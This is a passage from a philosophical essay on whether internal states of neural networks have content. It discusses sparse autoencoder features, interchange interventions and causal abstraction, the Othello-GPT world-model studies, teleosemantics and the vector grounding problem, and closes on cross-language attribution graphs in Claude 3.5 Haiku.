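The paper recommends restricting the explanations considered in the first case and using more targeted interventions in the second. The funeral sentence suggests that a better chosen experiment can help with underspecification too. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them, so the label for many features would be a short list. In the extreme case of the four-symbol program, the list includes chess and war, and no experiment on the program alone would shorten it.

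### Whose units these are

Even if a feature beats every baseline and its label passes every test, it is still a unit of the autoencoder, and somebody chose the number of directions and the penalty used to train that autoencoder. A different size would have given different units, as it did for San Francisco, and even the same settings can give a different dictionary when training starts from different random numbers.

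In Tian and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2, features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 directions, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. One cause may be *feature absorption*, as with the feature for women's names that left out "Lily". If a dictionary has features for both maths and algebra, the maths feature may stay inactive on algebra, even though algebra is one of the clearest examples of maths. This gap comes from how the autoencoder divides maths between its features, so the network itself may still represent maths properly.

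Finer features may not be easier to tell apart either. Ronge and colleagues found five features about coffee in layer 18 alone, with labels that mention things like café culture and coffee's "cultural significance". They picked ten terms to fit each label, such as "Latte art" for café culture. After they scaled the activations to make them comparable, the matching feature was the most active of the five for only two of the five sets of terms, compared with an average of one for guessing.

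*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one dictionary is the right one. A defender of features can agree and reply that what the dictionaries share is more stable than any single direction. Two surveyors who lay their grids at different angles over the same field will give different coordinates for a well, but the well is in the same place. Similarly, two training runs could find different pairs of directions that lie in the same plane, or more generally the same *subspace*. The five coffee features might together track coffee quite well even if none of them corresponds to its own label. Tian and colleagues suggest studying whether groups of features represent concepts more reliably than single features.

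I think this reply would answer the charge that a dictionary reflects only the researcher's choices, if the shared subspaces prove stable in practice. But the label would then apply to a subspace instead of a single direction. A plane contains infinitely many directions, and nothing about the plane identifies one of them as the concept of coffee. Stable subspaces would therefore support the claim that the network represents things to do with coffee, but not that it has a reusable part whose content is "coffee".

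### Why trained networks may still have content

If a method gives the same result for a random network and a trained one, the result is not evidence for or against content in the trained network. Similarly, when a scanner appeared to find emotions in a dead salmon, nobody concluded that living people have none. A pattern of activity can make sense under one label because of the texts, or because a reader saw only the best examples, so its coherence supports a claim about the network only to the extent that it exceeds what a suitable baseline produces.

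The random network is also a problem for the view that coherence is enough for content. Its coffee direction is active on the word "coffee" and not on other words, so one reading fits every case in which it is active. If that were enough, the network would have a state about coffee before it had learned anything. Someone could accept this and say that the state has a very thin content, such as "the word 'coffee' is here". That seems fair, but if content is this easy to have, we learn little about the network by finding that it has some.

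The same direction could be present before and after training and be active on exactly the same words, but later layers would use it to write about coffee only after training. Harding's second test, whether the system uses the information for its task, would therefore distinguish the trained network from the untrained one, even though coherence would not. Theories like Shea's, on which a state can get a function through learning, would also distinguish them. So the argument that features in trained networks have content has to depend largely on how the rest of the network uses them.

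## A same-or-different network and the limits of causal role

If a state's content depends on how the rest of the network uses it, a good starting point is a task simple enough that we can list every use. In a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983, participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs show the same relation. If one pair is two squares and the other is two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because the objects in each pair match. If one pair is a square and a circle and the other is a smiling and a frowning face, the answer is also yes, because neither pair matches. If one pair is a square and a circle and the other is two smiling faces, the answer is no, because only the faces match. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, and that two-year-olds can do it if they first get help with symbols.

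The obvious way to do the task has three steps. The first computes B₁, which is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't. The second computes B₂ in the same way for the faces. The third gives the answer C, which is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A network could get the right answers in quite a different way, but if it follows these steps, some state inside it plays the role of B₁. That state might seem to mean "the two shapes are the same".

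### Swapping a state between runs

*Causal abstraction* is a precise account of what it takes for a network to follow such an algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm, match each of its variables with some part of the network's state, and check that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. The usual change is an *interchange intervention*, which takes the new value from a run on another input:

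1. Run the network on two squares and two smiling faces. In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the answer is yes.
2. Run it on a square and a circle with two smiling faces, so that B₁ is 0, and record the part of the state matched with B₁.
3. Run it on the first input again, but replace that part with the recorded value.
4. See what it answers. In the algorithm, B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 1, so the network should say no, even though both pairs in front of it match.

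The network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps on which it gives the predicted answer. Unlike steering a feature to ten times its maximum, swapping uses only values that the network produces by itself.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which the correspondence is easy to see. One unit subtracts the second shape's number from the first's, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. Both units are therefore at zero when the shapes match, and exactly one is active when they don't. B₁ corresponds to this pair of units and is 1 when the shapes match.

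Variables are harder to locate in trained networks. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no groups of units that matched the variables in a network trained on this task. But they found a match after rotating the space of a layer's states, so that a variable corresponded to a position along certain directions instead of the activity of certain units. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation to bring the results of the swaps closer to the algorithm's predictions.

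### What the role settles

Geiger and colleagues claim that, at least in some cases, a causal role like this captures a vehicle's content well. B₂ passes Harding's three tests because its value correlates with whether the faces match, the algorithm uses that value to reach its answer, and the value can be wrong. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B₂ to 0, the algorithm treats them as different and gets the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that whatever part of a network corresponds to B₂ inherits its content.

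They assume, for simplicity, that the inputs and outputs already have content, and much of B₂'s content depends on this assumption. If the third and fourth inputs stand for faces, B₂ is about whether two expressions match. If they stand for arrows, the same variable is about whether two directions match. The causal role determines only that B₂ is about sameness, so something else, perhaps a causal theory like Fodor's, has to explain why the inputs stand for faces.

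This task is about the best case for a defender of causal role, though, because sameness is preserved by the one-to-one matching that can turn a chess reading into a war reading. The matching replaces each relation *R* with a relation *R′*. If *R* is sameness, *R′* is sameness too, because two things are identical exactly when their matches are identical. Even here, the role has to include what causes the state. If B₁ and B₂ both exchanged their two values, C would be unaffected, so the effects alone don't distinguish "same" from "different".

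Misrepresentation also depends on which algorithm we use to describe the network. Suppose a network wrongly classifies one particular mismatched pair as a match. We could say that its state misrepresents the pair. But we could also write a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception. That algorithm would fit the network perfectly, and under it the answer would not be a mistake. Geiger and colleagues say that to find an error we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest that we might do so because it predicts more, or because a larger system around the network treats the wrong answer as something to correct. The electrical outlet that looks like a face raises the same problem, but here the choice is between algorithms.

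### A layer that only copies

A smaller task shows how the swapping test can go wrong. A network receives two bits, *a* and *b*, and has to output 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Its hidden layer has two units, which just copy *a* and *b*. The output layer then compares them, so the hidden layer computes no part of the answer.

Somebody might propose that the network first computes a variable D, which is 1 if the bits differ, and then outputs D. To test whether D is in the hidden layer, we could start by matching it with the first hidden unit. If the base input is (1, 1) and the source of the swap is (1, 0), D is 1 for the source, so the network should output 1 after the swap. But the first unit is 1 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs 0. This swap gives the predicted output for only 8 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, those in which both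 inputs have the same second bit.

We can also describe the hidden layer in a different code, where *s* is *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the bits differ, and *t* is *b*.

| Hidden layer (*a*, *b*) | Recoded (*s*, *t*) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The code loses no information, since we can get back to the original bits with *a* = *s* XOR *t* and *b* = *t*. If we match D with *s*, the same swap goes like this:

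1. The base (1, 1) becomes (0, 1) in the new code.
2. The source (1, 0) becomes (1, 0), so its value of *s* is 1.
3. Putting that value into the base's code gives (1, 1).
4. Translating back gives *a* = 1 XOR 1 = 0 and *b* = 1, so we set the hidden layer to (0, 1).
5. The output layer finds that these bits differ and gives 1, as predicted.

This works every time. If we set *s* to any value *v*, the first hidden unit becomes *v* XOR *b*, and the output is

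$$(v \oplus b) \oplus b = v$$

where ⊕ is XOR. The test is passed in all 16 cases, and it credits the hidden layer with a variable that means "different". But the layer only copied. The recoding worked out whether the bits differed, and the translation back chose hidden bits from which the output layer would reach the answer we wanted. Nor can we object that the intervention forced the network into a strange state, because (0, 1) is exactly the state it would have had on the input (0, 1).

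Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit for Premack's task. One of its variables records whether the shapes match. Another holds the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. No variable records whether the faces match, but we can recover that by checking whether the two variables agree. Setting the recovered value is awkward because it requires replacing some of the circuit's functions, not just changing a number. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the vehicle of "the same" in such a circuit can't simply be a set of states, and that we have to think of it in terms of the operations that put the circuit into the state of representing "the same". That stretches the idea of a vehicle rather far, because an experimenter performs those operations.

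### Any algorithm in any network

The copying layer is not a freak case. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible recoding of each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
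- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in it in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Each input produces a different state, so the input can in principle be recovered from the state, and the map can encode it in full in every recoded value. A swap then produces combinations of values that no ordinary run produces. The map can translate each of these into any unused state, including one from which the later layers will give the answer the algorithm calls for. There are uncountably many such states, so an unused one is always available.

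Such a map might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Their flexible maps were reversible neural networks. They tested a network with three layers of 16 units on Premack's task, and four Pythia language models, with between 31 and 410 million parameters, on a second task. In that task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear.

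| Network | Algorithm | Map | Accuracy on test swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained | Compare each pair, then compare the results | Linear | Much lower in the third layer than before |
| Small, trained | The same | Flexible | Near the maximum in every layer |
| Small, untrained | The same | Flexible | Over 80% |
| Small, trained | Copy the first object, then do the rest in one step | Either | About 50% |
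| Pythia, all four sizes, untrained | Order of the names | Flexible | 100% |
| Pythia, 410 million, trained | Order of the names | Linear | Close to 100% |

The untrained language models can't do the task, so they break the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover them. Yet after a swap they gave the name that the algorithm predicted, so the map, rather than the models, must have learned the task.

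In the row at 50 percent, however, training didn't find a perfect map, though by the theorem one should exist for that algorithm. A flexible map could score over 99 percent on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but couldn't get above 55 percent when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for the complicated function in the proof. So in practice a flexible map can't yet find every algorithm everywhere, though it can find a reasonable one in a network that has learned nothing.

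Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised this problem when they argued that, on a naive view of what it is to run a program, ordinary objects run programs that nobody thinks they run. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar. The four-symbol program shows how the argument works. A rock is in a slightly different state every second. If we match its first state with ACB, its second with BD and its third with ACB, the rock has gone through the program's whole history.

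The usual answer is that the rock matches only what happened. If we wipe the program's tape and write ACB again, the program will write BD, but we can't infer from the matching what the rock would do if we interfered with it. David Chalmers also required that a program's states have parts, each corresponding to a part of the object. Interchange interventions are this sort of test, since we change one part and check what follows. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones. The theorem is narrower in one way, because a rock doesn't solve any task and so doesn't meet its assumptions.

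One response is to accept the result. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a network does implement an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if a map gives us full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they add that not every such claim explains much, and that causal role alone won't be enough for representation if we want to predict what a system will do in new situations. So we need a criterion beyond causal role to separate good maps from bad ones.

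### Simple maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes the recoding above, because XOR is not linear. The restriction also has a basis in how networks compute, independent of researchers' convenience. A layer in an ordinary network starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so the next layer could extract in one step whatever a linear map can extract.

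Without such a reason, what counts as "simple" would depend on the interpreter. Someone who always described the hidden layer as (*s*, *t*) would find *s* simple and regard *a* as a contrived combination of two values. The network's weights act on *a* and *b*, which is a reason to count those as the simple values.

Sutter and colleagues have some evidence for the linear restriction. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map was near perfect from the start. They say this makes them inclined to think that networks encode information linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned a bit of the task too.

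Allowing only linear maps can also exclude too much. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a state stored which symbol it was, while the state's size stored the symbol's place in the sequence. A linear map would miss this. The dilemma in the title is that researchers using flexible maps find algorithms that aren't there, but may overlook real ones if they use only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, which makes the risk of overlooking real algorithms look smaller for now.

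Requiring the map to be linear doesn't exclude even the copying layer. Suppose the output layer computes the size of *a* − *b*. Rotating the hidden layer's space by 45 degrees gives one axis for the difference between the units and another for their sum. In the swap from before, the base has a difference of 0 and a sum of 2, and the source has a difference of 1. Putting the source's difference into the base gives *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5. The output layer computes 1, as predicted, and the intervention again works in all 16 cases. It now puts the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary runs, which might make us suspicious, but the accuracy score doesn't reflect this.

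Swapping along a direction has a worse problem. Suppose one unit is 1 when two shapes match and −1 when they don't, but the later layers ignore it. A second unit is always 0, though the later layers would respond if it weren't. Swapping either unit between runs doesn't change the network's answer. But suppose we swap along the diagonal direction between them, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The swap raises the sum of the two units from −1 to 1 and keeps their difference at −1, so the new state is (0, 1). The second unit is now active, which changes the network's answer. The direction carries information about the shapes, and changing the activity along it changes the output, but neither fact has anything to do with how the network normally reaches its answer.

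Makelov and colleagues described this *subspace patching illusion* in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and others replied that such cases may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they are illusions depends on what one means by a cause. That reply may be fair if the question is only whether a direction can influence the output. For content, it also matters which pathway carries the influence, because a state can't get its content from a use it has only when someone tampers with the network. The pathway is fairly easy to check in this example, since the second unit's activation never changes in an ordinary run.

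### New inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't list. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. They conclude that generalization should be crucial to this kind of analysis. Geiger and colleagues agree, and cite work in which linear maps helped predict how a model would do on changed versions of a task, such as comparing a price in Turkish lira with two other numbers.

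This requirement is good at ruling out maps that memorize, but it doesn't rule out a map that computes the answer itself. If the copying network takes ten shapes, numbered 0 to 9, instead of two bits, its hidden layer can be recoded as *a* − *b* (modulo 10) together with *b*. The swaps then succeed for all 100 possible inputs, including any that nobody looked at when choosing the code. The map generalizes because it computes whether the two shapes differ, while the hidden layer still only copies them.

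We can also test whether the network generalizes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has mastered the task with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the three-step algorithm, she should manage shapes and arrows too. If she fails, the state we matched with B₂ meant only something like "same expression", not "same" in general. This is a useful test of how broad a state's content is, and the tester doesn't decide the result.

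However, the tester does decide which new inputs count as the same task. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that tasks are often vague, and say that claims about representation are closely connected to our explanatory aims. On this point they are close to the interpretationists. Two researchers with different aims could attribute different algorithms to the same network without either being wrong about it.

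### A variable the network reads

The remaining reply is that a variable belongs to a network only if the network itself reads it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish carrying information from using it, much as Harding does, and showing that a part matters from showing what it does. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain immediately stops it from singing, but a bird that has permanently lost the region soon recovers its song. Sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a part performs and predicting what should and shouldn't change when we interfere with it.

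The copying layer does badly on the second kind of prediction. Our swap turned the first hidden unit from 1 to 0. If another part of the network outputs the first bit, that output will now be wrong, although changing D should not have affected it. We could avoid this with a code that keeps *a* and changes *b* instead. But if the network outputs both bits as well as whether they differ, no code will work, because the algorithm allows D, *a* and *b* to take any of eight combinations and a layer of two bits has only four states. A layer with a third unit that holds D would pass. Units that can take any real value can represent more combinations, which is how the proof avoids this problem, but the example suggests that the choice of map is more constrained when a network uses its states in more ways.

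Reading is harder to define. If it only means that the output depends on the variable, the output layer does read *s*, since nothing else about the hidden layer affects the output. But the copying network has no place where the comparison is already done, so any part that depends on whether the bits differ has to compare them separately. With a real D unit, several parts could use the same result, and damaging that unit would cause errors in all of them at once. Researchers could look for this without recoding anything. It also fits the earlier requirement that conceptual content needs a reusable element, which an unshared result doesn't provide.

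Reading in this sense doesn't restart the regress of interpreters, because the later parts of the network only have to respond to the unit, as a lock responds to a key. Some vagueness remains, since every layer computes something from its input and we have to say how much it can compute and still count as reading. One weighted sum is a natural limit for a standard network, which justifies the linear restriction better than convenience does. But even one weighted sum can do the comparison, as it did with the rotated copying layer.

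The researcher still has to choose a map to find this out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetized. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart, and what we can discover about a network likewise depends on our tools. But the filing was magnetized before anyone tested it, and a unit that holds D for several later parts would do so whether or not anybody had a map of it. In the copying layer, by contrast, nothing had compared the bits until the researcher's code did.

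## A network trained on Othello moves

A network that predicts moves in the board game Othello has more to compute than the copying layer did. Two players take turns putting black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. At the start, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. If black opens with E3, the white disc on E4 is trapped between E3 and E5 and turns black, but a list of moves records only E3. White can then reply only at D3, F3 or F5.

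Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million games in which a computer picked legal moves at random. Each square was represented by an arbitrary symbol, 60 in all, because the four centre squares start out full. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained version. Memorizing games can't explain this, because another version, trained without any of the games that open with C5, was wrong only 0.02 percent of the time.

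The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got over 20 percent of squares wrong in every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with at least 25 percent on the untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), belonging to the opponent ("yours") or empty. Accuracy rose to as much as 99.6 percent, from about 75 percent for linear probes that classified squares by colour. A black disc that is never flipped switches between "mine" and "yours" whenever the turn changes, so "black disc on E4" would be a bad label for any of the directions these probes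 find, even though we can work out the colour once we know whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a network.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses these states. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in seven language models that they trained on Othello, including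 Mistral and LLaMA-2.

### The board, the moves so far or the next moves

The network's internal states could represent the board, the list of moves so far or the set of legal next moves. Given the rules, the list determines the board, and the board and the turn determine the legal moves, so we can't learn much from correlation alone about which of the three a state represents.

The direction for "empty" fits the list of moves about as well as it fits the board. Nanda and colleagues found that parts of the first layer copy forward information about which squares players have used. This information points almost directly away from "empty" (cosine −0.86), so the "empty" direction amounts to "nobody has played here".

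"Mine" and "yours" are more informative because they depend on which discs have flipped, but overall accuracy can still mislead. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, meaning the score that some simple part of the input already gives. A reasonable floor for Othello is a board on which discs never flip. After E3, that board is right about 63 of the 64 squares, all but E4, so the flipped discs are the ones to check. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could also detect which discs each move flips, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 97 out of 100.

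Changing the rules separates the board from the list of moves more directly. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on several variants of the game. In one variant, a move that traps three or more discs in a line flips only the two at the ends, so the same moves can lead to a different board. Linear probes could read the appropriate board for each variant from the networks' internal states. The board these states match therefore depends on the rules that produced the training games as well as on the moves.

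The set of legal moves is also a poor candidate, because changing the state for E4 should affect different moves in different positions. If the state stood for one particular legal move, changing it should always add or remove that move. After E3, for example, changing E4 from "yours" to "mine" should make F3 illegal and make C4, E2 and E6 legal, while in another position the same change should affect other squares. The low error rates after the edits show that the network's predictions mostly follow this pattern, so the state for E4 behaves like a disc, whose effect depends on the discs around it.

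*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict moves, but Nanda and colleagues sometimes found correct move predictions in earlier layers than a fully correct board. This happened from about the middle of the game and became more common towards the end. Perhaps a simpler method works when few empty squares are left. The network still used the board states late in the game, though, since editing them reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

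### A board that never existed

If Othello-GPT's internal states are about a board, we can ask which board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the discovery of these states with a story in which something calls out legal moves during your game, and you then find two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. On a causal account like Fodor's, the seeds can be about your board because your game led to their arrangement. The 20 million training games had no players and no discs, so nothing similar connects Othello-GPT's states with a board.

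Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games, which people presumably played on real boards. Its best probe error was 9.4 percent, and 5.17 percent of its top predictions were illegal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a further problem, which Vafa and colleagues discovered. This network can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, whereas the network trained on random games treats the same board as the same state. The championship network therefore represents boards less well than the random-game network, even though it has a better causal connection to them.

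A supporter of the causal account could say that the states denote the board record that the game-generating program presumably kept in memory. But no such record exists when a researcher types in a new list of moves. Positions that no legal game can reach are even harder for the account to explain, because neither a player nor the program could have produced them.

The network handles those positions by combining states that it also uses elsewhere. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, a distinction that a collection of separate probes doesn't capture. A causal theorist could say that the parts get their denotation from their causes and then combine into new positions, just as someone who has seen horses and horns can imagine a unicorn. That would explain how the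 championship network's states can denote unreachable positions, but in the other network no disc ever caused even the parts.

### What training makes a state for

According to *teleosemantics*, a state's content depends on what it has the function of tracking, a function it gets through natural selection or learning. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because only pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and passed them on. A state that fails to perform its function still has that function, as a stopped heart does, and so it misrepresents. This also offers an answer to the disjunction problem, because the cases in which a state misled the system don't explain why the state persisted.

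Othello-GPT acquired its states by gradient descent. If the next move in a training game is *m*, and the network gave it probability *p*(*m*), training changes each weight θ by a small step of size η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}, \qquad L = -\log p(m)$$

After E3, the network predicts best by giving D3, F3 and F5 a probability of one third each, assuming they are equally common in the training games. Its average loss *L* is then log 3, or about 1.10. Suppose instead that it treats E4 as still white. It might give 19.8 percent each to C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5, the legal moves on that board, and leave 1 percent for F3. Its average loss would then be 2.61. Training will tend to change the weights so that the state for E4 matches the disc, because a match improves predictions.

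Natural selection chooses among many animals, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. But the weights that produce the E4 state still persist because of what they did in the past, which is enough for a function in this sense. Each candidate content requires a different function:

| What the state for E4 is about | Function it would need | What would make it wrong after E3 |
|---|---|---|
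| The board | Tracking who owns the disc on E4 | The value "mine", although the disc is black and white is to move |
| The list of moves | Recording which moves the players have made | A value that goes with a different opening |
| The legal next moves | Tracking where the player may go | A value that goes with C4 being legal |

Landau and Keren stress that a state's function also depends on the parts of the system that use it, so the fact that the loss depends only on the next move may not be enough to support the last row. Cao and colleagues recount that other researchers found neurons, mostly in layers 5 and 6, that check whether a move would trap a disc. This check is reliable only if the states it uses match the discs. Training therefore favoured keeping "mine" and "yours" as states about the board. The early states that record which squares players have used could still be about the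 list, and the final layer's states could be about the next move.

In a July 2026 paper, Landau and Keren criticize the hypothesis that large models converge on the same representation of reality. They argue that, besides comparing the models' geometry, researchers would have to identify the parts that carry content, explain how those parts contribute to success or failure at a task, and trace their causal role. Researchers studying Othello-GPT have done all of this for a small world.

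### A wrong disc

Suppose the network registers the move E3 but fails to flip E4, so its state for E4 is "mine" when white is about to move. The network then predicts C4, which would be legal if E4 were white. Its record of the moves is correct, and C4 follows from its states for the squares. On the teleosemantic account, the mistake is in the state for E4, which failed to perform its function of matching the disc.

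Othello-GPT makes mistakes in ordinary games. Cao and colleagues found that it assigns little probability to illegal moves early on, but 7.1 percent by the last move it can predict. The probes also read the board less accurately near the end of the game. To show that a wrong disc caused an illegal prediction, researchers could check whether the move would be legal on the board that the probe reads. They could then correct the disc inside the network and see whether the prediction becomes legal. Li and colleagues did the opposite, changing a correct board to an incorrect one.

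In one example from that study, the next layer restored the original disc after the first edit, and later layers stopped restoring it only after repeated edits. This looks like error correction, which would be a reason to call the edited state a misrepresentation whatever a researcher thinks of it. But the next layer may have recomputed the disc from activations the edit didn't change.

### The vector grounding problem

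Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use Othello-GPT in a broader argument that some states of language models refer to the world. Their problem adapts one that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of symbols after another without learning what any of them stands for. Language models seem to be in the same situation with lists of numbers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether those numbers can mean anything without an outside interpreter. Like Harding, they hold that a state must carry information that the system uses, and that the state must be able to be wrong. They add that the information must come from a causal connection with the world, and that the state must have acquired the function of carrying it through selection or learning.

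They think the causal connection is easy to find, because people wrote the training text and the world affected what those people wrote. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never come across any either, and rely on what others have said.

The function is harder to establish because training on text rewards only predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *proximate* function and argue that states can also serve an *ultimate* function by serving the proximate one. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing the descriptions. They claim only that this happens in limited domains, and Othello is their main example.

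The E4 example supports their answer to the next-token objection, because tracking the disc improved the network's predictions. It is weaker evidence that the network's states refer to the world. They say the accuracy of those states depends on the actual position in the game. But in a computer-generated game, the position follows from the list of moves and the rules, much as a sum follows from its numbers. A network could therefore be right about the position without being connected to anything in the physical world, such as uranium.

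Function doesn't fully remove the ambiguity in Fodor's chess and war programs. If two clans captured 64 villages from each other by the rules of Othello, records of their raids could be identical to the training lists, and training on them would produce the same network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts the convention that matches each symbol with a square among the "bridge principles" connecting the network to the game. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled symbols. The network's directions for the two versions matched almost perfectly after a rotation, so the structure it learned doesn't depend on which symbol stands for which square.

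A teleosemanticist can reply that the training lists came from Othello and not from villages. That is a fact about the network's past, so it doesn't require anyone to interpret the network's states now. But for the random games, the program's output was presumably Othello because a programmer meant it to be. An interpreter therefore still seems to have contributed something, though before training and not afterwards. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about exactly determinate content are misguided if a theory of content is meant to explain how systems work. This seems reasonable for explaining the network's predictions, but it means that "disc" is a more specific label than the network's workings support.

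Their second argument applies to chatbots. After the first phase of training, developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to prefer the better ones. If people choose the more accurate answers, training strengthens states because those states help the model give true answers. Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having content and lacking it. They reply that whether a model's states refer to anything is a separate question from how impressive the model is.

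I think a harder objection is that the judges reward what they believe. If they all share a false belief about uranium, training strengthens whatever produces that falsehood. The resulting states might have the function of tracking facts about uranium or the judges' opinions, which differ only when the judges are wrong.

### A network with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact duplicate of a living person. This duplicate, Swampman, talks like the original, but neither selection nor learning shaped his states, so they have no functions. The classic teleosemantic view ties content to that history, so it oddly implies that his states have no content.

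Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a *Swamp LLM*, an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. They accept that its states would have no content, because nothing would make some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its weights result from the original's training.

This is hard to accept in the Othello case. A probe would read the board from the duplicate just as accurately, and editing E4 would change the same predictions. If content is supposed to explain what a network does, it seems strange that only one of two internally identical networks should have it. A defender can answer that content also explains why the states match the board. They match in the trained network because matching improved its predictions, but in the duplicate they match by luck.

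Landau and Keren describe a milder version of the view, due to Shea. Swampman starts without settled content but gains it as he learns from feedback, so evolution isn't necessary. A person would gain it quickly because people can't help learning, but a network's weights usually stay fixed once training ends. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief further training would begin to give the duplicate's states functions. Without that training, the duplicate could predict legal moves for years and have no content, unless adapting to examples in its input counts as learning.

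If history matters, no experiment on a finished network can establish what its states are about, because the duplicate would give the same results. Researchers would also need evidence about how the states arose. They could save copies of a network during training and check whether the states for flipped discs came to match the board as the loss fell.

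## One feature for several languages

Othello-GPT uses its states for discs to predict moves in one game, but concepts are more versatile. Somebody who has the concept of an opposite can apply it to "small", "hot" or "early" in every language they speak. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They had the model complete the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese, and traced how it arrived at the word for "large" in each language.

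### Tracing three answers

A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. The team trained a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features to replace the MLP layers. Unlike an autoencoder, a transcoder reproduces what the MLP layers compute, so researchers can work out how much each active feature contributes to later ones. For a given prompt, this produces an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are features and whose edges are their influences on each other. The researchers delete the weak nodes and edges, then group features with related meanings by hand.

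The three graphs had the same outline. Features for "small" and for opposites led to features for "large". In parallel, other features tracked the language, such as one that responds to an opening quotation mark in French text. These led to features that make the model output a word in that language.

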